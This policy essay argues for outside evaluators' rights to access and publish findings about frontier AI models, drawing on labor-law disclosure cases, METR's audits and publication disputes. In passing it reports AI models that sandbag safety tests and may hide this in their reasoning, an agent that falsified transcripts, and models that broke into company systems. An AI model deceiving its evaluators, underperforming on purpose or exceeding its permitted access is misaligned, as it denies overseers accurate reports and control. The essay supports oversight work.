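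A developer that wants to protect its model's internals can argue that an auditor with enough queries doesn't need them. The evidence on fairness gaps supports this argument, and so does a medical experiment. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predicted how stroke patients would fare. In some, they reversed the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts.

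Liu and Yang also had GPT-6 Astra write a formula that imitated each model. For two networks, it did this both with and without access to the weights, and the access made a negligible difference. The formula accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation in the network's outputs with access and 94.7 percent without it.

But the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The AI also produced many false alarms. Sixty percent of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but small. An auditor who can query a model without limit can at least check each report with more queries.

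The developer's argument fails when the outputs contain no trace of what the auditor is looking for. In the test with substituted answers, a detector that saw only predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. The argument also fails when only a very rare input triggers the misbehavior, because random queries will probably miss it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a general version of this point and shows that choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't remove the limit. White-box testing can overcome the limit in theory, but an auditor would still have to recognize the trigger's traces inside the model, and *AuditBench* results suggest that this is often difficult.

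Lie detection partly supports the argument. Thirty times as many transcripts made up for most of the loss from the missing layer, but an auditor with both the extra transcripts and the layer did clearly better. Each transcript was also labeled to show whether the reply was a lie, which ordinary queries don't provide. An auditor of a closed model would have to work out those labels itself, and a developer can't supply them simply by raising a limit on queries.

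A developer that relies on this argument should also have to provide the queries. Auditors who get less than a week, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, have neither the access to the model's internals nor the time they would need to work without those queries.

### Fixing access by audit question

A general right to white-box access would not suit many audits. An auditor checking a lending model for discrimination would receive internals that barely improve the estimate, and the developer would take a security risk for little benefit. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would still lack the training data. An entitlement should therefore list what an auditor may have for each question, including the depth of access, the number of queries and the computing capacity.

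It could also let the developer offer a substitute, such as more queries in place of activations, if the developer shows that the substitute works. To show this, the developer could plant a fault in a copy of its model and have one group of auditors search for it with access to the model's internals and another with the substitute. The method of Goyal and colleagues requires every level of access, as well as knowledge of the right answers. Only the developer of a closed model can provide these, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof. An employer that claims it lacks money has to support that claim for much the same reason.

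The evidence so far shows no good substitute for some kinds of access. To find out whether a model is hiding an ability, an auditor needs to be able to train the model. To look for a harmful behavior that might have a rare trigger, the auditor needs access to the model's internals and training data, though even these may not reveal it.

Legislators should be cautious about writing the results of these experiments into law. Goyal and colleagues tested small classifiers and open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and nobody has measured the same curves for the leading closed models. Techniques are also changing quickly, as the progress on hidden-goal denials shows. A statute would be safer if it established a right to whatever access a question requires and left the specific access for each question to rules that a regulator can revise. The EU already does roughly this, with a broad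 power in Article 92 and the details in the Commission's procedural rules.

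## Confidentiality as a reason to refuse

A developer may accept that an audit requires its model's activations and still refuse to share them because they are secret. American employers make the same argument when unions request information. The National Labor Relations Board weighs the employer's reason for secrecy against the union's need for the information, and it expects even an employer with a good reason to look for another way to meet that need.

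### The tests at Detroit Edison

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979). In 1971, Detroit Edison, a Michigan electricity company, had six openings for workers to maintain and calibrate the instruments at its Monroe power plant. All ten workers at the plant who applied failed the company's aptitude tests, and the company gave the jobs to people outside the group the union represented there.

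Under the union's contract, promotions went by seniority unless the candidates' abilities differed significantly. The union thought the tests were unfair and took the dispute to an arbitrator. To prepare, it asked for the test questions, the applicants' answer sheets and their scores. The company provided its studies of how well the tests predicted job performance. It later added the scores without names and, as its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court, 146 sample questions similar to the real ones. But it withheld the real questions, the answer sheets and the named scores.

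It gave two reasons. An aptitude test stops working once applicants have seen the questions, so a leak would have ruined tests that the company had spent considerable time and money checking. The company had also promised applicants that their scores would stay private.

The company offered a solution to each problem. It would show the tests and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice, and it would release the score of any worker who signed a waiver. The union turned down both offers. It objected to hiring an outsider for ordinary grievance work, and it did not ask the ten workers to sign.

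The Board ordered the company to give everything directly to the union. The union could use the tests in the arbitration, but could not copy them or show them to workers, and had to return them afterwards. An appeals court upheld the order.

The Supreme Court reversed the order on the tests by five votes to four. It held only that the Board should not have made the company hand them directly to the union. It did not decide whether the company had a duty to disclose them, because the company had not properly raised that objection before the Board. Justice Stewart reasoned that the restrictions were only as effective as the penalties for breaking them. The union had not been a party to the appeals court's enforcement case, so a court might be unable to punish it for breaking the restrictions. And nobody could punish it for an accidental leak, which the Court considered the most realistic danger.

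The Court held, six to three, that the company had done its duty by offering to release the scores if the workers consented. In the past, some workers had been harassed and had left the company after their low scores became known. The union could easily have asked ten people for a signature, and nothing suggested that the company had invented its concern to obstruct the grievance. Stewart rejected the view that a union's interest in relevant information must always prevail.

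Justice Byron White dissented on both points. He noted that the union had dealt with the company since about 1943 and would not want to damage that relationship by leaking the tests. A leak would also hurt members who had passed fairly. He thought that requiring a psychologist would take away part of the union's job, and that the fee might discourage a union from asking at all. On the scores, he argued that everyone already knew all ten applicants had fallen short, and that the union might be unable to find a pattern of bias if some of them withheld consent.

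White was probably right that the union would not have leaked the tests on purpose. He was less convincing about whether it might have leaked them by accident, since he offered little beyond his confidence that the union would be careful.

The arbitrator had decided the grievance without the union seeing the tests. He found them reliable but concluded from the company's statistics that the passing score was too high. Three of the ten workers had only just missed it, and one of them got a promotion. The material the company was willing to share was therefore enough to expose one fault, although it could not have shown whether a particular question was biased.

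### The rule that followed

The Board now handles a claim of secrecy in three steps, once it has decided that the information is relevant:

1. The employer must show that it has a legitimate and substantial interest in secrecy.
2. The Board weighs that interest against the union's need for the information.
3. The employer must offer an accommodation, which is an arrangement that meets the union's need while protecting the secret.

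The NLRB (2015) has confirmed that it treats statements by witnesses in the same way as any other material that an employer calls confidential.

Some employers fail at the first step because they don't show that the information is confidential, which leaves the Board with no confidentiality interest to weigh. In July 2026 Harvard University lost a case over a written report about a member of its police officers' union. According to the NLRB (2026), the report was plainly relevant and Harvard had not shown that it was confidential.

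The usual example of the second step is the Board's 1991 decision in *Pennsylvania Power*, about a company that ran a nuclear power plant. After tips from informants, the company tested 16 workers for drugs and fired five who tested positive. The union asked for the informants' names and addresses because a personal grudge might have been behind the tips. The Board let the company withhold them because other workers might harass the informants, which could discourage future informants from coming forward. But the union still needed to know what the accusations were, so the Board ordered the company to summarize them.

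The NLRB's *Metropolitan Edison Company* (1999) concerned a smaller crime at another nuclear plant, Three Mile Island. After a tip, security staff watched Ned Eppinger, who chaired the union's safety committee, and saw him take food from the cafeteria without paying. The company fired him. The union suspected that managers had been looking for an excuse to fire him and asked who had given the tip, but the company refused to say.

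This time the Board gave secrecy less weight, because stolen food put nobody in danger and there was no evidence that anyone would retaliate against the informants. Even so, the Board did not order the company to name them. It found that the company had broken the law by rejecting the request without offering an alternative, and ordered it to negotiate one.

One Board member, J. Robert Brame, objected that the company had already given the union its investigation report, which contained everything the informant had said. He complained that employers would now have to guess what more to offer. His complaint is fair, because the Board did not say what a good offer would have been. The majority replied that the two sides could usually work this out better than the Board could, and that it knew of no such case that had returned to the Board because the two sides failed to agree.

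### The chemical cases

The cases closest to AI oversight began in 1977, when a national union of oil, chemical and atomic workers urged its local branches to investigate dangers at work. The branch at a 3M plant in Minnesota asked the company for illness and death statistics, the results of medical studies, data on exposure to radiation and heat, and the generic names of all the substances the plant used or made. The branch at a Colgate-Palmolive plant in Kansas sent almost the same request. A different union, at a Borden plant in California, asked for a list of raw materials.

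All three companies cited trade secrets. 3M gave the union nothing and told it to rely on the company to keep workers safe. Colgate's plant manager called the request a fishing expedition.

In April 1982 the Board found that only a tiny fraction of the substance names at 3M were trade secrets. It ordered the companies to hand over everything else, after removing anything in the medical data that could identify a worker. It also ordered them to negotiate conditions under which the unions might see the few secret names.

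Both sides challenged the orders, and the D.C. Circuit's *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983) upheld them in full. Judge Harry Edwards called it "patently fallacious" to expect a union to trust an employer's good intentions about its members' health. But he refused the unions' request that the Board declare them entitled to the secret names whatever the conditions. If the two sides could find conditions that protected the secrets, he wrote, an employer that still refused would probably break the law. If no such conditions existed, the Board might have to let the employer withhold the names.

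The ruling came more than five and a half years after the request to 3M, and it gave the union only a negotiation over the secret names. Getting a quicker answer requires a rule that sets the conditions in advance, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) soon wrote one. An appeals court held in 1985 that the first version's definition of a trade secret gave chemical makers more protection than state law did, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of Am., AFL-CIO-CLC v. Auchter*. OSHA (1985) then revised the definition and the rules on access for workers and their representatives.

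Under the current rule, a manufacturer may keep a chemical's name secret but must still disclose its hazards. In a medical emergency, it must immediately give the name to the treating doctor. At other times, workers and their representatives can get the name if they explain in writing why they need it and why other information would not be enough, and sign a confidentiality agreement.

AI developers could face a similar rule. A developer might keep a training method secret, for example, but have to disclose any known effect of that method on the model's safety. It would have to reveal the method to an evaluator who showed that the known effects were not enough. The rule would also stop a developer from following 3M's example by withholding a thousand test logs because a few mention something secret.

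### Four kinds of secret

AI developers cite trade secrets, the security of their model weights, the privacy of their users and the danger of the information their models contain as reasons to withhold information. A leak would harm different people in each case.

Trade secrets include a model's architecture, or internal design, and the methods used to train it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned of an improvement early could save a lot of money. The developer would bear most of the loss, which would shrink as rivals found improvements of their own.

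Developers may also have illegitimate reasons for withholding such information. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company can keep its training data secret to defend against copyright claims. It can also gain from being vague about which version of a model it is offering, because it could then give evaluators a version that does well in tests and sell customers a more useful one. To prevent this, a developer could give each version an arbitrary number, which would identify the model without revealing anything about its design.

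Leaked model weights could hurt people with no connection to the developer, so the developer has a very good reason not to let copies leave its premises. It has a much weaker reason to refuse tests that evaluators could run on its own machines.

Users' messages are like the test scores at Detroit Edison, because the secret belongs to someone other than the company. Disclosing them can do real harm, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages. But many records an overseer wants, such as logs of a developer's safety tests, need not contain any user's messages. When they do, removing names may not be enough, since the details of a conversation can identify someone. The developer could ask some users for consent, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, which is the problem White saw with the waivers.

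Some records contain dangerous knowledge, such as a test transcript that explains how to grow a pathogen or a description of the gaps in a filter. A leak would harm the public. The risk of showing a record to someone depends on who they are, since a government biologist may learn nothing new from the transcript. This danger justifies limits on who reads a record and where, but rarely a refusal to show it to any qualified expert.

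### METR's two security incidents

In *Detroit Edison*, the Court worried most about accidents. METR (2026) has since described two of its own.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in the software, much of which AI had written, turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key that METR used to access a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of credit, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR had no bill to check.

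In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only data from public models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

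METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual spending. This account comes from METR's own post, though an outside security firm checked its findings on the first incident. METR made minor changes to the post's wording after showing it to several AI companies.

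Developers can fairly cite these incidents as evidence that a careful evaluator with a strong reason to protect its reputation may still make mistakes. An evaluator can also do harm without leaking anything. According to a statement quoted in *6th August 2026* (Willison, 2026), Meta blamed the testing company Irregular for mistakenly giving one of its models internet access during an evaluation, after which the model broke into another company's systems.

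But the incidents don't justify a general refusal. The stolen key gave access only to public models, because METR had kept its most sensitive access away from staff who did not need it. METR's list of the data it handles does not mention weights. Developers have security failures too. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into OpenAI's internal systems. Whether refusing a particular request is justified depends on how much risk one more reader adds, and that depends largely on whether the reader takes any of the material away.

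### Accommodations and their limits

The psychologist in *Detroit Edison* was a neutral expert who could read the secret and report on it without disclosing it. Evaluators already do something similar for the public, as METR did when it read Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. But the public did not choose METR, whereas the company in *Detroit Edison* let the union choose the psychologist. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. An expert can also miss things that the people who asked for the information would have noticed.

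Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can read records without taking copies. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, including supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and records of every file a visitor opens. These precautions protect documents better than ideas, since evaluators still remember what they read. If file access is recorded, the developer can also see what interests the evaluator.

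A developer could forbid evaluators to work for its competitors, so that they don't carry ideas to them. A short ban on taking a job at a rival seems reasonable, because many trade secrets lose their value quickly. A ban on evaluating rivals would do more damage. METR could not have examined four companies for its Frontier Risk Report if each had demanded exclusivity, and an evaluator that could study only one developer would depend heavily on it. The evaluator can instead assign a separate team to each developer and keep the teams' files apart, though in a small organization this would leave each team short of people.

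A controlled interface lets evaluators run approved kinds of analysis on a model without receiving its weights. Bucknall and colleagues think a contract could stop evaluators from using output probabilities to work out a model's design, and that software might one day detect the unusual pattern of queries involved. The larger problem is that the developer operates the interface. In one proposed design, the developer would have to read and approve all the code an evaluator wanted to run.

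A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip where a program can run on secret data from two parties without either seeing the other's data. In principle, a developer could put in its model, an evaluator could put in its questions, and only the scores would come out. Andrew Trask and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, but their version could only run a fixed set of questions, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved had to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

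A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a color-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colors. Your friend holds them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts (1/2^20). After 20 correct answers, your friend can be nearly certain that the colors differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

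A developer could use the same principle to prove that a particular model achieved a given score without revealing the model's weights. It would first publish a kind of digital fingerprint of the model, which would commit the developer to those weights. It could later prove that the model it sells has the same fingerprint as the one evaluators tested.

These proofs require a lot of computation for large models, and they can only be used for questions that someone has already stated precisely. A developer can prove that its model scored 90 percent on a test, but the proof won't show whether the test was good or whether a worse result is missing from the file. A proof about a set of logs also wouldn't help if an agent had falsified the logs beforehand. METR found the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case because its investigators and their AI agents could read them.

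### What evaluators need to hide from developers

Most of these methods protect the developer, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that this neglects evaluators, who also have secrets to protect. A developer that has seen test questions can prepare its next model for them, and even knowing how an evaluator calculates scores may let it inflate them. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves.

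Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the air pressure, and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

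They define the problem with sets. P_M is the information the developer wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the developer. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the developer needs to know about the evaluator's work. If these overlap too, the problem is mutual. A developer has some reason to watch an evaluator, for instance to check that someone with an unrestricted model is testing it and not using it for an attack, but the developer may also see the evaluator's test questions while watching.

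Some developers offer customers a setting under which the developer promises not to keep any data. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this setting, or whether anyone could check that a developer keeps the promise. The organizers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld another set entirely to avoid the risk. The European Commission can order a company to stop logging during an evaluation, but a private evaluator has to negotiate for this, and the developer can refuse.

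In 2023, Anthropic gave a reason to let developers see more. It said it could have helped METR, then called ARC Evals, find more worrying behavior in a model if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help by giving evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew. They suggest that an accrediting body could reassure the public without revealing the tests by approving evaluators who meet a quality standard.

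*Detroit Edison* supports the evaluators. The Court protected the test questions because a test is worthless once the candidates have seen it, and in an AI evaluation the questions belong to the evaluator. A developer that wants to check an evaluator's conduct could accept a review of the logs by a neutral expert, similar to the solution the company offered in that case.

### Testing the defense on raw chains of thought

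Suppose an evaluator with a legal right to information is checking whether a new model deliberately does badly on safety tests. The evaluator asks the developer for the raw chains of thought from those tests. They are clearly relevant, but the developer refuses, citing confidentiality.

The developer can make a good case for keeping the text confidential. Rivals could train their own models on it and cheaply gain what the developer paid a great deal to create. METR itself classes hidden chains of thought as sensitive. An overseer could also leak the text by accident. In May 2026, METR discovered that a database it had accidentally exposed contained some sensitive model outputs. Some of the text may also contain dangerous details about biology or hacking.

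The developer could add an argument like the one about informants in *Pennsylvania Power*. If outsiders judge a company by what its models write as they work, the company will be tempted to train the models to write more reassuring things. The models' chains of thought would then be less useful to everyone, including the company's own safety staff. The developer might therefore offer a summary instead, as the Board ordered in that case.

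The evaluator would reply that a summary cannot answer its question. In *Pennsylvania Power*, the union could learn from a summary what the informants had alleged. Here, the evaluator needs to know whether a model recognized a test and chose a wrong answer, and the only sign of this may be one sentence in a long transcript. Either the developer, whose claim is in dispute, or another AI model would have to write the summary. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to summarize transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, its summaries did not make clear that one agent had been deceptive.

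The evaluator could also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all shown METR raw chains of thought, so they evidently consider the risk manageable when they choose the terms. A developer is already tempted to train its models to sound reassuring whenever its own staff read the chains of thought, and an outsider who can ask about training is more likely to discover that it has done so.

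The developer passes the first step because its commercial interest is legitimate and substantial. At the second step, the evaluator's need seems greater, because the developer would lose some of its lead if the text leaked, but the public may face a danger nobody has measured if the evaluator misses a model that hides its abilities. The balance would be different if the evaluator were checking for discrimination in lending, which it could do from the model's answers alone.

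The third step is to decide how the evaluator sees the text. A flat refusal would fail, as it did in *Metropolitan Edison*. The developer should probably be able to insist that named evaluators read the transcripts on its own machines, take no copies, and leave passages about pathogens to colleagues with the relevant expertise. If the developer offered these terms and the evaluator still demanded its own copies, the evaluator would be in much the same position as the union that turned down the psychologist.

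The developer's offer would also have to let the evaluator choose which transcripts to read, search them with its own software, and have enough time to do so. The developer should not be able to see what the evaluator searched for. If the developer's computers cannot provide this, a neutral third party could host the transcripts. A developer that rejected that as well would have to explain what harm it still feared.

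## Who decides what an overseer may publish

A contract has to grant an evaluator the right to disclose information separately from the right to see it. A developer can let an evaluator read a model's chains of thought and still forbid the evaluator to tell anyone what they contain. Transluce's contract has a similar arrangement for one of OpenAI's internal models.

The harm that disclosure can do depends on who receives the information. A developer's board of directors may already have access to the company's secrets, and it can order managers to delay a release. A government can keep most secrets, and it can force the company to change if a law gives it that power. The public can't give the company orders, but customers, investors and voters can put pressure on it, and outside scientists can check an evaluator's reasoning. Anything released to the public is also available to rivals and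 criminals.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who report to their own agency and to the bank's board. US rules generally keep supervisors' findings from the public. This secrecy is tolerable because the agency can act on the findings. METR has no such agency to act on its findings, so it needs a broader right to publish than a bank supervisor has.

### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

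In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and promised "editorial independence". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes a September 22 document in which OpenAI endorsed editorial autonomy but also mentioned the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

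Evaluators had by then set out their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, published an open letter on September 18. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have:

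- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors;
- access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish their results;
- protection from retaliation.

They also wanted each company to bring in evaluators with different views and specialties. These terms are sensible, though METR and its partners would benefit from them. Evaluators aren't really free to publish if the company can punish them, and if they can reach the board, they can report findings there that are too sensitive for the public.

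Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies still wanted strict control as late as October 5, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

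The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Control over publication would not prevent this kind of leak, because an evaluator who changes jobs takes the knowledge along without publishing anything. It does address a problem that another person described to Reuters, which is that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information the company regards as crucial intellectual property. For example, the computing power used in a training run would interest both a competitor and anyone trying to predict how capable the next model will be.

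Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators are allowed to say when it has made large cuts.

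Neither reply quite meets the September promises. A newcomer may well misread the data, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft and would not need the power to block it. OpenAI's assurance covers large cuts but not small ones that matter, such as removing the one number a conclusion depends on.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*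 (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Before METR, Anthropic had given the role of embedded evaluator to Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, in September. The Next Web, the outlet Stan writes for, noted that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fee, though Faculty's managers may want the contract renewed. If Anthropic treats Faculty as one of the new firms whose reports it approves, it both pays the evaluator and decides whether the public can read the findings. Readers would then have less reason to trust a favorable report from Faculty than one from METR.

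### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included metrics from the main stages of training, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

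Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit about equally well.

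When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase in how fast Anthropic improves its models. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but was much less sure of the 80 percent figure.

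In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since someone who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

Anthropic's redactions covered most of the best evidence. Anthropic told METR they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers learn that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but not how METR looked for one.

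Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their AI research. This argument is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy, because if rapid AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check the argument.

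### Judging a conclusion without its evidence

Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers can still check what the public evidence supports. The benchmark scores give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is compatible with almost no acceleration and with nearly a tripling, so they do not establish on their own that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast. METR's confidence in that figure must come partly from evidence that outsiders cannot see.

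There is also some evidence that neither METR nor Anthropic wanted this result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the result is awkward for Anthropic, which said publicly in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. This makes it less likely that the finding was invented, but it is only modest reassurance, because a company preparing to sell shares might not mind investors hearing that its research is speeding up.

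Anthropic's future public models will allow a better check, because they should continue the steeper trend if the company's progress has doubled in speed. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could instead see a single jump, followed by the old rate.

A second evaluator with the same access would be even more useful. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to combine it. Another team might therefore read the same records and arrive at a different number.

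### Redaction summary statements

METR now opens its reports with a redaction summary statement. In it, METR briefly explains what the developer had the right to remove, whether the developer removed anything, and whether the removals mattered to METR's conclusions.

A notice disclosing the developer's control over publication can reassure readers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after it read the draft. They had begun the work before Anthropic announced its new terms, and had seen only its internal risk report.

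| METR report | What the developer could remove | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Its own confidential information | Nothing else important was missing, apart from what the report noted |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Any part, or the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

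Anthropic's right over publication in November was much broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR's assessment had started in August, so older terms may have applied. If so, METR's next assessment will be a better test of the October announcement.

METR's November report also included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table shows readers what kind of evidence is missing, though METR warns that it could hardly describe some of the redactions without revealing what was redacted.

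Such a statement doesn't show readers how strong the missing evidence was. METR decides which redactions count as important, and readers have to trust that decision too. The statement also covers only what METR saw and wanted to publish, not records that the developer never showed METR or evidence that the developer left out of its own report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

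Editing can change a reader's impression even when the developer deletes nothing. Radar Digital notes that after OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They disclosed this, but readers cannot compare the two versions. If a developer vetoes a report, no such disclosure appears.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators can't publish information that staff are afraid to give them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

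The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider who hasn't seen the messages or the policies can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator may still send it something the company's rules forbid. The remaining staff may not know what they're allowed to share either, and the safest course for them is to say less.

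SB 53's whistleblower protections offer little help to a developer's employees who share information with METR, because METR is not a public authority. An evaluator's contract with the developer could protect them by listing what they may share and barring the developer from punishing honest mistakes. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

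### The argument for a right to publish

The case for letting evaluators publish without the developer's approval has four premises:

1. People outside the company bear part of the risk, so they should have a say in whether to accept it.
2. They cannot judge the risk from the developer's account alone.
3. An evaluator can correct that account only if the developer cannot choose which findings come out.
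4. Evaluators can publish their key findings without doing more harm than good.

Few people would reject the first premise outright, but a developer could argue that a government should speak for the public, and that the evaluator therefore need only report to the government. The second premise is hard to dispute after Anthropic's August report, which left out the company's own view that the speed-up might be more than twofold.

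The third premise holds even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the developer hires one and must let it publish, an unsafe model gets a clean report 20 percent of the time. If the developer can hire five who work independently and block the reports it dislikes, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

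Cotra wants evaluators to publish their conclusions and as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists, who unlike company employees gain little from faster development, could then form their own views. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. Her other reason is that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

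This last reason conflicts with Anthropic's defense of its redactions. Cotra wants rivals to copy good ways of monitoring a model, whereas Anthropic doesn't want them to copy ways of speeding up research. Both can be right, so a publication rule should treat evidence about monitoring differently from evidence about research speed. METR's November assessment is an unusually hard case because it was about research speed. Most evidence about whether a company's safeguards work should be easier to publish. Cotra accepts that some limits will remain. The Hugging Face report, for example, explained METR's methods but did not include its prompts or code.

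Most objections concern the fourth premise. Developers worry about leaks to rivals, but a rival would learn little about how to speed up its own research from the bare conclusion that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. The rival might invest more in automation once it knows that automation works. That is a real drawback, though publishing the methods would be much worse.

An evaluator can report that a model gave instructions for growing a pathogen, or that a filter failed, without printing the instructions or describing the filter's weakness. If even that would help an attacker, the evaluator can delay publication for a few weeks while the company fixes the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

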